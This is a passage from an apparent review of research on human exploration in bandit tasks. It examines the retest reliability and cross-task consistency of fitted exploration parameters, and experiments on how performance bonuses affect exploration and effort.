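Simple models are still easier to interpret. Researchers can compare a learning rate between groups or relate it to brain activity, but a single network weight usually means nothing on its own. Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* trains a network on simulated players to estimate a standard model's parameters round by round. The parameters can then change during a session but keep their usual meaning.

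Most bandit studies also have too little data for a network. A typical session has 100 to 300 choices, and few laboratories can recruit the hundreds of people needed to train a teacher network. Even for Kasenberg and colleagues' monkeys, recurrent networks predicted choices worse than the handcrafted model did, probably because the data set was too small. Ding and colleagues could fit QCARE to only 75 choices.

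A simple model may be good enough for average behaviour. Navarro and colleagues' Kalman filter followed people's average performance closely with no fitted parameters. Someone who wants to know whether people explore less when payoffs are stable gains little from predicting an extra 8% of individual choices.

The missing structure matters more when researchers use the parameters to describe individuals, because regularly checking all four options in order can lower a person's estimated inverse temperature, as careless key-pressing does.

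## Whether a person's fitted exploration is stable across tasks and time

A model can predict someone's choices well even if its parameters describe nothing lasting about that person. Most people favour arms that have paid well, so one set of typical parameter values already predicts many choices. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, had 50 people play a restless four-armed bandit twice, two weeks apart. They fitted a learning model to the first session and used it to predict choices in the second. With each person's own earlier parameters, the model gave that person's choices an average probability of 42%, compared with 25% for guessing, but the group's average parameters predicted the choices about as well, with no significant difference. In a gambling task with no learning, the same people's own earlier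 parameters predicted their choices better than the group's average did.

To call a person a keen explorer, we therefore also need evidence that they get a similar score when they repeat the task (retest reliability) and score high in other tasks that call for exploration.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Retest reliability is roughly the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from lasting differences between them. At 0.5, half of the variance comes from those differences, and the rest comes from luck, mood and anything else that changes between sessions. Low reliability limits how strongly scores from two tasks can correlate.

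Suppose that people's willingness to explore has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that two tasks both measure exactly this trait. Each task also adds its own noise, again with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the scores in each task is 10² + 10² = 200, of which the trait contributes 100, so the reliability is 100/200 = 0.5. The two sets of scores have only the trait in common, so their covariance is 100, and their correlation is

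100 / (√200 × √200) = 0.5

The underlying traits are identical, but the scores correlate at only 0.5. In general:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in task A × reliability in task B)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 between them would appear as 0.2. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation.

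### Five tasks and four questionnaires

In *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* (2024), Anvari, Billinger and colleagues gave 678 people in Britain five tasks and four questionnaires about exploring. A month later, 254 of them repeated all the tasks and questionnaires. Participants earned a bonus for points in all five tasks.

In the bandit task, players made 40 choices among five buttons in each of four blocks, and the screen showed each button's record. In the alien game, they designed artworks by turning ten features on or off, and alien buyers paid more for some combinations than for others. In the box task, players paid a small fee for each box they opened and kept the value of the best one. In the sampling task, they could try two buttons up to 100 times before choosing one to be paid from. The fifth task was an observe-or-bet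 game with coloured lights, like Navarro and Newell's.

Anvari and colleagues measured exploration in the bandit task as the share of choices that switched to a different button and, separately, as the share that went to any button except the one with the best average so far. The second measure is based on how ε-greedy defines exploration, but it is a simple count, not a fitted parameter. A player who stays with the second-best button never switches, yet counts as exploring in every round on the second measure. In the researchers' simulations, the two measures could be unrelated or even negatively correlated, so the choice of measure can affect who counts as an explorer. In the main study, they correlated positively.

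| Measure | Correlation between sessions |
|---|---|
| Bandit: share of switches | 0.51 |
| Bandit: share of choices away from the best record | 0.49 |
| Alien game: size of changes to the best design | 0.64 |
| Alien game: number of new designs | 0.69 |
| Boxes opened | 0.44 |
| Samples taken | 0.47 |
| Rounds spent observing | 0.54 |
| Questionnaires | 0.59 to 0.77 |

People's behaviour in each task was thus moderately stable, but it was a poor predictor of their behaviour in the other tasks. The only clear correlations between tasks were between the size of changes in the alien game and the two bandit measures, at just 0.17 and 0.23. For most other pairs, the data ruled out a correlation as high as 0.2. These pairs included sampling and observing, although both measure how often people gather information before acting on it. An earlier study of 56 people found a correlation of −0.33 between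 those two, and Anvari and colleagues' pilot with 38 people found 0.44, so small samples can easily give misleading results in either direction.

The researchers also looked for a general tendency to explore that could explain all the scores, but the statistical model that best explained the data did not include one. It grouped the two bandit measures together, the two alien measures together and the questionnaires together, and left the other three tasks separate. *Self-guided transitions and creative idea search* describes a similar result from von Helversen and colleagues, who used a foraging game, a hiring game and a five-armed bandit. They found three correlated tendencies, one for each task, instead of a single one.

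Noise alone can't easily explain these results. With the reliabilities in the table, an observed correlation of 0.23 corresponds to a true one of about 0.4. If the tasks measured one strong common trait, many of the observed correlations would be around 0.5.

### Three bandit tasks with fitted models

Perhaps those five tasks were too different from one another. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) used only bandit tasks, namely the Horizon Task, a two-armed bandit in which some arms drifted, and a restless four-armed bandit. It compared fitted parameters as well as simple counts. Of the 357 people who took part online, 175 passed the quality checks in both sessions, which were six weeks apart.

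They estimated two main parameters in each task: directed exploration and what they called "value-guided exploration", the weight people gave to differences in estimated value. Despite the name, a high weight means that choices follow the estimates closely, as with a high inverse temperature. In the Horizon Task, they at first used the customary measure, the change in each weight from short games to long ones.

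The first fits had two evident faults. In the two-armed task, the model also included Thompson-style random exploration, which the fit could hardly distinguish from value-guided exploration, so when one estimate was too high, the other tended to be too low. Witte and colleagues therefore removed random exploration from the model. In the Horizon Task, the fits relied on the difference between scores in short and long games, which can be much less reliable than either score. If the two scores each have a reliability of 0.8, are equally spread out and correlate at 0.6, the reliability of their difference is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, because subtracting removes much of what is stable about a person and keeps the noise from both scores. The revised fits used long games only.

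| Task | Value-guided, first fit | Value-guided, revised | Directed, first fit | Directed, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Task | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Restless bandit | 0.47 | not revised | 0.51 | not revised |

The revision greatly improved the retest reliability of one parameter and slightly lowered that of the other three. Directed exploration in the Horizon Task became less reliable, so subtraction was not the only cause of its low reliability. Witte and colleagues had also halved the usual number of games to 80 and hidden past payoffs, which may have made the task's measurements less reliable. The plain share of switches had a reliability of 0.56 to 0.69, depending on the task, which was higher than that of any parameter in the first fits. It also correlated at 0.36 to 0.49 between tasks, but it doesn't show why people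 switched.

Value-guided exploration barely correlated between tasks in the first fits, with a correlation of −0.17 between the two-armed and restless bandits. After the revision, the published results imply correlations of about 0.32 to 0.42. Directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed and restless bandits, but only weakly between either bandit and the Horizon Task. The revision changed these correlations little.

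Witte and colleagues then estimated what the three tasks had in common, which filters out much of the noise specific to each task. The resulting factor for value-guided exploration correlated at 0.78 between sessions. They could estimate a second common factor, for directed exploration, only in the second session, so they could not test its stability over time. This second factor also reflected mostly behavior in the restless bandit.

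### Tasks in which exploring earns little

A test of directed exploration should give people a reason to explore. Witte and colleagues checked whether tasks do this by simulating players with different parameter values and comparing their earnings. A larger uncertainty bonus raised earnings strongly in the restless bandit and slightly in Witte and colleagues' two-armed task. It did not raise earnings in the Horizon Task or with the payoffs from Fan and colleagues' two-armed study.

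In the Horizon Task, the four instructed rounds usually determined which machine would have the better average after the first free choice. With Witte and colleagues' payoffs, choosing the less-seen machine on the first free choice of a long game never changed which machine had the better average. With the noisier payoffs from an earlier brain-stimulation study, it did so in 12.5% of long games with unequal information. The change improved the player's judgement in about three quarters of these games and made it worse in the rest.

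The participants could not know this in advance, and picking the less-seen machine was still a sensible precaution for someone new to the game. But a high score for directed exploration in a task like this doesn't show that a person explores well when exploring helps, because it could equally reflect curiosity or a failure to notice that the extra information is useless.

Many people didn't seek uncertainty. In the restless bandit, where doing so was most beneficial, they avoided uncertain arms on average in both sessions. In the Horizon Task, they chose the less-seen machine more often in long games than in short ones, as earlier studies had found. But their preference for it in long games was weak in the first session and indistinguishable from zero in the second. Most of the difference between long and short games came from avoiding that machine in short games.

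### Personality, anxiety and impulsivity

Witte and colleagues found no significant link between the common factors and questionnaires on curiosity, openness, mood, anxiety or depression. Directed exploration correlated at 0.15 with self-reported exploration and at −0.01 with openness. Value-guided exploration correlated with the same two measures at 0.05 and −0.13. They tested 175 people, so they could have missed a weak link. A strong link is unlikely, because nearly all the correlations between tasks and questionnaires in Anvari and colleagues' larger sample were reliably below 0.2.

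Working memory was a better predictor, correlating at 0.37 with value-guided exploration and at 0.16 with directed exploration. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression tended to have lower working memory scores, so a study that measures only anxiety and exploration could find a link that is partly due to memory. This might explain results such as Fan and colleagues' link between physical symptoms of anxiety and reduced directed exploration, but Witte and colleagues did not test it on those data.

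Some evidence points the other way. Dubois and Hauser (2022), in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, tested 580 people on a three-armed relative of the Horizon Task. The data supported their preregistered prediction that impulsive people would more often choose at random regardless of value. Their task often included a plainly bad option, which makes such choices easier to detect. But people picked it in only 3.9% of short games and 5.0% of long ones, so the measure depends on rare events. Carelessness might also produce both bad choices and odd questionnaire answers. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' restless bandit, a similar parameter for random responding had a retest reliability of 0.01, and simulations showed that the fit recovered it poorly. A link found with random choices in one task may therefore not appear in another.

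### Specific habits, noisy measures and people who change

Low correlations between tasks could mean that exploration depends on the situation, or that the measures are too noisy to reveal a general trait. Directed exploration in the two-armed and restless bandits had reliabilities of about 0.5, so the highest correlation to expect between them was also about 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.39 is more than three quarters of that, so noise explains most of the apparent disagreement between these two similar tasks. This comparison may overstate the role of noise, however, because people played both tasks in the same session, and being tired or distracted that day would have affected both scores.

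The case for task-specific habits is stronger when the tasks differ more. Anvari and colleagues' correlations remain modest even after correction. Anvari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people searched for rewards both on a spatial grid and among abstract patterns, with the same reward structure. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.43 for random exploration and 0.18 for directed exploration. Changing how the task looked was apparently enough to change who sought out uncertainty, although noise will have lowered these correlations too.

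Anvari and colleagues' bandit measures were highly consistent from block to block within a session, and simulated players with fixed habits had a retest correlation of about 0.95. In real people, the correlation was only about 0.5 after a month, probably because many of them approached the game differently the second time, as well as because of measurement noise.

Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, tracked such changes by testing 90 people every week for 12 weeks. In their two-armed bandit, reliability was 0.49 for the weight on value, 0.61 for directed exploration and 0.62 for random exploration. With the same fitting method, reliability was close to 1 for simulated players whose weights never changed. This was partly because the method pools each person's data across weeks, and reliabilities were lower without pooling. All three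 weights rose with practice, and the two for exploration jumped between the first and second weeks. People in a better mood gave slightly less weight to uncertainty.

If people's exploration changes from week to week, a longer session won't fix low reliability, but averaging several sessions might. When one session has a reliability of 0.5 and the changes are unrelated from one session to the next, the average of four sessions has a reliability of 0.8.

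A stable score may still measure something other than exploration. Jach, Cools and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, found a common dimension across nine tasks, with directed exploration at one end and random exploration at the other. This is evidence against the idea that people have a separate habit for each task. But Witte and colleagues found that people who gave more weight to uncertainty also followed estimated values more closely, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two factors. Someone who scores high on both may remember payoffs well or may be trying harder, and researchers cannot tell from the fitted parameters whether either of these, rather than a taste for exploring, explains the scores.

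## Payment experiments in exploration tasks

Researchers can study effort more directly by changing what people earn for playing well, but with the usual bonuses, people gain little by doing so. Ding and colleagues ran a 100-round online game that paid 3 pence a point. Perfect play earned an average bonus of £1.80, only 30 pence more than choosing by coin toss every round.

A player who has to find out which arm is better can expect even less. Suppose the player tries each arm ten times and then stays with whichever did better. They will settle on the right arm about 82% of the time and score about 55 points, for a bonus of £1.65. That is 15 pence more than they would earn by tossing a coin for each choice. The standard deviation of a score is close to 5 points, so luck changes the bonus by about the same amount.

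Doubling the rate to 6 pence a point makes perfect play worth 60 pence more than coin-tossing, but it also raises the coin-tosser's bonus from £1.50 to £3.00, so most of the extra money is paid regardless of how people play. A researcher could instead pay 18 pence for each point above 50 and nothing for the first 50. A perfect player would still earn about £1.80, while a coin-tosser would earn only about 36 pence on average, from occasional lucky scores. The gap between their bonuses would be nearly five times as large as at 3 pence a point, although more participants would receive no bonus.

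Some bonuses are smaller still. Anvari and colleagues used a bandit task in which 100 points were worth one penny. Participants in a search task in *Don't Give-Up* received a fixed £2.40 and an average bonus of about 16 pence for 23 minutes.

Payment experiments can test three separate things: whether a bonus changes behaviour compared with a fixed fee, whether a large bonus has more effect than a small one, and whether it matters which part of the session counts towards the bonus. A bonus may make people concentrate even if doubling it has no further effect. A bonus that counts from the first round gives people a reason not to explore early on.

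### Doubling the value of a point

Ding and colleagues had found that people keep trying the weaker arm for so long that it lowers their scores. To test whether higher pay would change this, they paid 40 people 6 pence a point in the 100-round game and a control group of 42 people 3 pence a point.

The people with higher stakes averaged 52.2 points, lower than the control group's 54.4 (p = 0.02). Their exploration hardly differed. The fitted parameter α, which is higher when exploration fades faster, averaged 0.312 with higher stakes and 0.345 in the control group (p = 0.72).

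This result is only weak evidence that the extra money did harm. Luck in the payoffs alone gives scores a standard deviation of 5 points, so the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The observed difference is only twice that, for a p-value of about 0.05. The published p-value is lower because scores within these groups seem to have varied somewhat less than expected from luck alone.

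Ding and colleagues also compared the same control group with people who had five practice rounds and with people who saw a reminder of how many rounds were left. Neither the practice nor the reminder had a clear effect. A single p-value of 0.02 is more likely to arise by chance when researchers make several comparisons. Ding and colleagues explicitly mention random assignment only for the reminder condition.

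The higher-stakes group's lower average score is also hard to reconcile with the small difference in α. If luck had no effect on the scores, the averages would mean that people chose the better arm in 61% of rounds with the higher stakes and 72% with the lower ones. By a rough calculation from the model, the difference in α would lower a player's score by about half a point at most, which is too little to explain the drop. Comparing how often each group actually chose the better arm would show how much of the difference in scores came from lucky and unlucky payoffs.

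The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of stakes on exploration. Based on the p-value for α, doubling the rate could plausibly have changed α by anywhere from about −0.22 to 0.15. An increase of 0.15 would have raised it from 0.345 almost to 0.5, the value for Thompson sampling. An improvement in scores would also have been hard to detect, because the control group already scored within a point of the player who tries each arm ten times and had little room to do better. A study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain.

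### A flat fee or a bonus

In *Variability and harshness shape flexible strategy-use*, Pope-Caldwell, Deffner and colleagues (2024) ran the same four-armed bandit task with and without a bonus, in separate studies. On each turn, players chose one of four jars, which poured 1 to 100 units of water into a tube. Every time the tube reached 300 units, rain put out one of the fires in a forest. Everyone played four blocks of 75 choices. In two blocks the same jar was always the best, and in the other two the yields changed drastically. The tube leaked in one block of each kind.

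In the first study, 100 people each received a flat £2.34. Reviewers suggested adding real stakes, so the researchers ran a second study in which 199 people each received £1.50 plus 3 pence for each full tube. The bonus averaged £1.55 and ranged from £1.11 to £1.77, so the best player earned 66 pence more than the worst over 300 choices.

When the yields were stable, the bonus made no clear difference, and both groups chose the best jar about 95% of the time. When the yields changed, people with a bonus seemed to explore less. The table shows 95% ranges for how much lower each measure was with a bonus, so a positive number means less switching or exploration. A high payoff is 55 units or more.

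| Measure, when yields changed | Intact tube | Leaking tube |
|---|---|---|
| Switching after a high payoff (percentage points) | 1 to 19 | 0 to 14 |
| Switching after a low payoff (percentage points) | −3 to 12 | −3 to 11 |
| Fitted exploration (the model's scale) | −0.14 to 0.69 | −0.05 to 0.63 |

The fall in switching after a high payoff is only just distinguishable from zero. Switching is also an imperfect measure of exploration, because a player who tries a new jar and then returns to a favourite switches twice but explores only once. Pope-Caldwell and colleagues therefore also fitted a learning model. Its ranges include zero for both kinds of tube.

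The bonus can't have improved choices by much. With changing yields, people picked the best jar 39% to 43% of the time without a bonus and 41% to 45% of the time with one.

We also can't be sure that the bonus caused the difference in switching, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The average age was 28 in the first study and 39 in the second, and the mix of countries differed too. Adjusting for age and sex did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Besides changing the link between pay and performance, the second study raised average total pay from £2.34 to £3.05 and cut the guaranteed part by 84 pence.

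Pope-Caldwell and colleagues think that people are more likely to stick with what works when failure has worse consequences. The leaking tube is a cleaner test of this idea because the same people played with and without the leak. When yields changed, the leak's effect on switching after high payoffs was between a 2-percentage-point rise and an 11-point fall in the first study, and between no change and a 6-point fall in the second. These results are in the expected direction but weak. Only about two people in five reported feeling more than slightly stressed when the tube leaked, so the game may not have felt very harsh.

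Alternatively, the bonus may have made people pay attention, so they switched less often out of boredom or carelessness. But a careless player should also leave the best jar when yields are stable, and the bonus did not reduce switching in that case. Boredom might still matter more when no jar is clearly the best.

Very few experiments, if any, appear to have randomly assigned people to a fixed fee or a performance bonus in an ordinary bandit task. The remaining evidence comes from related tasks, in which people also explore but the choices are structured differently.

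### The same money, with and without conditions

Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017), in *What to Choose Next?*, kept the amount of money the same and varied only whether people had to earn it. In their path-finding task, players saw one picture at a time and clicked on one of four disks to move to another. From any given picture, each disk always led to the same next picture. Players had 15 minutes to reach a goal picture as many times as possible, starting again from a distant picture after each success.

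Fifteen people received 0.25 Swiss francs each time they reached the goal. Another 15 received a fixed sum, which the researchers matched to the earnings of one person in the bonus group. This matching avoids a problem with Pope-Caldwell and colleagues' comparison, in which the bonus also raised total pay, but the experiment's description does not mention random assignment.

The bonus group explored about as much as the other group, measured by how many of the four disks people tried at each picture (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations). The groups also found short paths at about the same speed. They differed by 0.27 standard deviations in how often they reached the goal, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

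With only 15 people in each group, though, the true difference in exploration could be up to about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction. If a bonus changed behaviour by half a standard deviation, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

In one of the fitted models, the bonus group did have a higher learning rate (p = 0.03) and a shorter memory for the steps leading up to the goal (p = 0.05), which Tartaglia and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of urgency. But this model fitted the choices worse than the two others they compared, whose parameters did not differ between the groups. The difference may therefore reflect the choice of model more than how the players behaved.

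Tartaglia and colleagues report that participants enjoyed the task, and suggest that reaching the goal may have been rewarding enough without extra money. Consistent with this, Eckstein and colleagues' participants played a bandit game well for flat pay.

### When a better prize may exist

The size of a reward can also affect exploration by changing what people still hope to find. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 people searched a larger network of pictures with three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. They had to reach any goal five times and received its value each time. In practice, the network always led a player to the same goal, and the researchers chose its value at random for each person.

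After the first success, a player whose goal was worth 4 francs knew there was nothing better to find, while one whose goal was worth 2 francs had good reason to keep looking. The network also contained a trap for curious players, a set of 50 pictures that followed one another at random and never led directly to a goal.

People whose goal was worth less searched longer before returning to it and spent more of that time among the random pictures. Both correlations with the goal's value were about −0.5. The 2-franc players did not shorten their searches over the four later rounds, although they could have worked out that the random pictures led nowhere. Some of the 4-franc players also kept visiting these pictures. People in all three groups drew the network much better than chance afterwards, so they hadn't simply got lost.

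Modirshanechi and colleagues compared several models of what attracted people. A model in which people seek pictures they have rarely seen predicted choices better than one in which they seek information about how the network works. A player who seeks information should lose interest in the random pictures once there is nothing more to learn from them, while one who seeks novelty may keep looking at them for much longer.

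All the participants had the same payment rule, and the 4-franc players explored less at least partly because they had no better prize to look for. These results therefore don't show that higher pay reduces exploration. Time spent among the random pictures cost the 4-franc players no money, so their detours show that people will explore without a financial reason when exploring is free, but not that they would pay to explore.

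The exclusions may also have exaggerated the effect of the prize. The researchers excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of steps in the later rounds, which the researchers saw as a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, where long searches were the strongest evidence of exploring for its own sake.

### Paying only for late success

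Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested whether it matters when performance starts to count towards pay. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Each round, they chose a location, a price, a colour, and the amounts of sugar and lemon, from more than six million possible combinations. They then saw their profit and a hint from customers about one of their choices.

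A letter from the previous manager, who had never tried another location, recommended a fairly good recipe for the business district. The school was more profitable, but only with a very different recipe, so players who moved there usually earned low profits while they learned what the customers wanted.

The researchers randomly assigned people to contracts. Some received a fixed wage of 50 francs a round, with each laboratory franc worth one cent. Others received half of their profits from all 20 rounds, and others received half of their profits from only the last ten. Everyone also received $10 for turning up.

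| | Fixed wage | Half of all profits | Half of late profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| Choices away from the business district, first ten rounds | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| Ended at the best location | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Average profit per round, in francs | 102 | 96 | 111 |
| Average time on the decision screen, in seconds | 24 | 30 | 31 |

People paid only for the last ten rounds explored more in the early rounds, were more likely to end at the school and made higher profits than people on either of the other contracts, even though they were paid less on average. They also worked as hard in the unpaid first half as people who were paid from the start, presumably because what they learned would be useful later.

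The comparison between the fixed wage and the ordinary profit share is closest to the choice that most bandit researchers face. People with a profit share spent about a quarter more time on their decisions and tended to keep fuller notes, but they did not get better results. Only 40% of them ended at the best location, compared with 60% of people on the fixed wage, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). They seem to have put their effort into improving the old manager's recipe. A bad round at the school lowers a person's pay under a profit share but not under a fixed wage.

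Risk aversion may be part of the reason. Among people with a profit share, those who were more cautious in a separate gambling task explored less and were less likely to find the school. The fixed-wage group showed no such pattern. But caution could not be randomly assigned, so something else associated with it may explain the link.

A contract can also act as a hint. Someone who hears that only late profits count may guess that the best strategy takes time to find. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-based contracts and had them roll a die to decide which one they got. Everyone had the same hint, but 69% of those with the late-profit contract ended at the best location, compared with 39% of those with the ordinary profit share. The hint therefore can't explain most of the effect.

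Removing the protection from early failure reduced exploration. Another group received the late-profit contract with a warning that the game would end after ten rounds if their profits until then were too low. In those ten rounds, they chose a location outside the business district 47% of the time, compared with 82% without the warning. Promising 250 francs to anyone whose game ended early raised this to 59%.

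### A bandit with two rounds

Ederer and Manso also ran a much simpler game, which is close to a bandit task and shows why timing matters. In each of two rounds, a player could stay at home or look for gold on one of two mountains. Mountain 1 had an independent 50% chance of yielding 100 nuggets in each round. Mountain 2 had a 35% chance of being rich. If it was rich, it yielded 100 nuggets in both rounds, and if not, it yielded nothing in either, so one visit was enough to learn whether it was rich. A trip cost the player 0.25 nuggets for Mountain 1 and 0.75 for Mountain 2.

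Suppose the player keeps 10% of the gold. A trip to Mountain 1 then earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 = 4.75 nuggets on average. A first trip to Mountain 2 earns only 0.35 × 10 − 0.75 = 2.75, but the player learns whether the mountain is rich and can use that in the next choice. If it is rich, the player returns and earns 9.25. If it is poor, the player goes to Mountain 1 and earns 4.75 on average. The second round is therefore worth 0.35 × 9.25 + 0.65 × 4.75 = 6.33 on average. The table shows the total for both rounds, assuming that the player makes the best choice in the second.

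| First choice | Paid for both rounds | Paid for the second round only |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 + 4.75 = 4.75 | 0 + 4.75 = 4.75 |
| Mountain 1 | 4.75 + 4.75 = 9.50 | −0.25 + 4.75 = 4.50 |
| Mountain 2 | 2.75 + 6.33 = 9.08 | −0.75 + 6.33 = 5.58 |

When both rounds count, what the player learns on Mountain 2 does not quite make up for the lower earnings in the first round. Exploring becomes the best choice when only the second round counts, because the player has no first-round earnings to lose.

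Thirty people played under each contract. When both rounds were paid, 9 started on Mountain 2, compared with 24 when only the second round was paid. Three nuggets were worth a dollar, so the best first choice beat the next best by only 14 cents under one of these contracts and 28 cents under the other. These differences are about as small as the value of skill in Ding and colleagues' game, yet people's first choices differed greatly between the two contracts.

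The likely reason is that the contracts changed which option had the higher expected payoff. In an ordinary bandit task, doubling the value of a point doubles every possible bonus, so the strategy with the highest expected bonus stays the same. Higher stakes can then affect exploration only indirectly, for example by making people try harder or take fewer risks. So a weak effect of stakes on exploration would not be surprising, even among people who care about money.

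Under a fixed wage, 25 of the 30 people stayed at home in the first round. Staying at home was the best-paid choice, because a trip to either mountain cost money and could not earn any, so this result is not strong evidence that people stop trying without a bonus. The lemonade game is a better guide to effort, because trying took only the player's own time and attention. Many people on the fixed wage tried anyway. Their note-keeping fell into two groups, with some recording all of their choices and others recording none.

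### From lemonade to bandits

In most bandit experiments with a bonus, points count toward the bonus from the first choice, as profits do under the ordinary profit share. Such a bonus may make people work harder but also less willing to explore. If people with a bonus switch options less often, as they seemed to in Pope-Caldwell and colleagues' second study, they may be concentrating more, avoiding risk or both.

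Exploring less can help or hurt performance, depending on the task. The lemonade game started people off with a decent but inferior strategy, so those who stayed with it missed the best location. In Ding and colleagues' game, people tend to explore too much, so a bonus that discouraged exploration could raise their scores. Payment can therefore affect performance differently across tasks even if people respond to the money in the same way.

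Huang, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, describe a repeat of the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. They registered it in March 2025, and the latest version of the entry, from March 2026, lists the experiment as ongoing, with an end date of 15 April 2026 and no results. The planned groups are the same size as the originals. If the true success rates are 40% and 80%, as they were for the two profit-based contracts, groups of this size will almost certainly detect the difference. But if the true rates are 60% for the fixed wage and 40% for the ordinary profit share, the sample from either country alone has only about an even chance of detecting it.

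## Payment and effort in other mental tasks

Only a few payment experiments have used tasks that involve exploring, but many have tested memory, judgement and problem solving. Those results can help predict what a bonus will do in a bandit task, because in all of these tasks a bonus can affect performance only by changing effort.

### From pay to effort to results

For a bonus to raise people's scores, it must make them try harder, and trying harder must help. Roughly:

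gain in score per extra pound = (extra effort per extra pound) × (gain in score per unit of effort)

If either factor on the right is close to zero, the bonus barely changes the score. If the second factor is negative, a bonus that raises effort will lower the score.

The first factor is small when people are already trying hard. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) point out in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* that some people enjoy mental effort and are especially likely to volunteer for experiments. The first factor can also be negative. Gneezy describes an experiment he ran with Rustichini in which people answered IQ test questions. Those who received a small payment for performance did worse than both those who received none and those who received a larger one. A small payment may make a task seem unimportant, or make an enjoyable puzzle feel like badly paid work.

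The second factor depends on the task and on what people already know. Camerer and Hogarth call effort "labour" and people's skills and strategies "capital". Someone who lacks the right strategy can't make up for it by concentrating, and people rarely acquire much new capital in an experiment lasting an hour or two. A task may also be so easy that nearly everyone does well without a bonus. Or the payoffs may be almost flat, as in Ding and colleagues' game, where careful play earns little more than careless play. Flat payoffs also weaken the first factor, because people who notice that careful play earns them almost nothing extra have little reason to be careful.

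In a Nairobi study that Gneezy also describes, Enke and colleagues gave people reasoning problems that often lead to mistakes. When the stakes exceeded a month's pay, people spent 40% longer on their answers, but their accuracy improved only slightly or not at all.

Extra effort can also do harm. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues found that very large rewards could lower performance in tasks that draw on memory, creativity or motor skill. People under pressure may start to monitor actions they normally do automatically, or become too agitated to think clearly. Even without such pressure, a bonus can lead people to abandon a good simple strategy. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which people used students' grades to predict which of them had won honours. The experimenters gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. People with no bonus mostly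 followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right.

### A review of 74 experiments

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of performance pay, often including zero. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped most often in judgement and decision tasks where diligence improves the result, such as remembering a list or keeping track of past outcomes to predict the next one. It also helped with dull clerical work, which people may otherwise lose interest in.

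One of the studies, by Libby and Lipe, found that the extra effort people made when paid for performance helped recall much more than recognition. People studied 28 accounting controls, such as a rule for handling spoiled cheques. Some received a flat $2, and others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, with $5 prizes for the best five. Those paid per item worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group. When people only had to recognise the items on a longer list, the averages were 16.3 for those paid per item and 15.8 for the flat-fee group.

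Pay often made people's responses less variable even when their average performance stayed the same. In a bandit task, a bonus could therefore raise the fitted inverse temperature noticeably without producing a detectable gain in points. In Ding and colleagues' game, for example, someone who chooses the better arm 80% of the time instead of 70% earns only 2 more points on average over 100 rounds.

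Camerer and Hogarth also found that introducing a bonus changed average behaviour more often than increasing one did. Doubling an existing bonus, as Ding and colleagues did, may therefore fail to show an effect that comparing a bonus with fixed pay would reveal.

Camerer and Hogarth's review is limited as evidence. It includes every relevant article from four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998, but its other studies are ones they happened to know of, and they call the paper an informed essay. Other reviews differ on how often pay helps. Gneezy reports that Bonner and colleagues found better performance with incentives in about half of the studies they reviewed, and that Jenkins and colleagues found no relation between incentives and performance quality. Of the 186 studies Hertwig and Ortmann surveyed, only ten varied payment, and five of those found no significant overall effect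 on performance.

### Three ways to pay for one answer

*How different types of participant payments alter task performance* (Brase, 2009) compared the three usual kinds of reward. Each of 704 students at the University of Missouri attempted one problem that required combining a starting probability with new evidence. The problem came in five versions, all with the same correct answer, 10 out of 28. The hardest version gave the information as percentages, and easier ones gave it as counts of cases, with or without a picture.

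One group received course credit, and a second received a flat $5. The third received $3 for taking part, plus $6 for the correct answer. The table shows the share of each group that solved the problem.

| Version of the problem | Course credit | Flat fee | Performance pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| Percentages with a picture | 28% | 27% | 40% |
| Counts | 24% | 29% | 55% |
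| Counts with a picture | 40% | 33% | 66% |
| Counts with a picture to work on | 55% | 44% | 63% |
| All versions | 29.5% | 27.7% | 46.6% |

The flat fee worked no better than course credit, and performance pay worked much better than either. The performance group received $5.84 on average, compared with the $5 flat fee, so the amount of money is unlikely to explain its advantage. The most common wrong answer, which took little effort because it repeated a figure from the problem, made up 23% of answers with performance pay, 32% with course credit and 38% with the flat fee.

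Brase recruited the three groups separately instead of assigning students to them at random. The students who earned course credit were taking introductory psychology, while the rest came from other psychology courses. The groups came from the same university and were similar in age, but they may still have differed in ability or interest.

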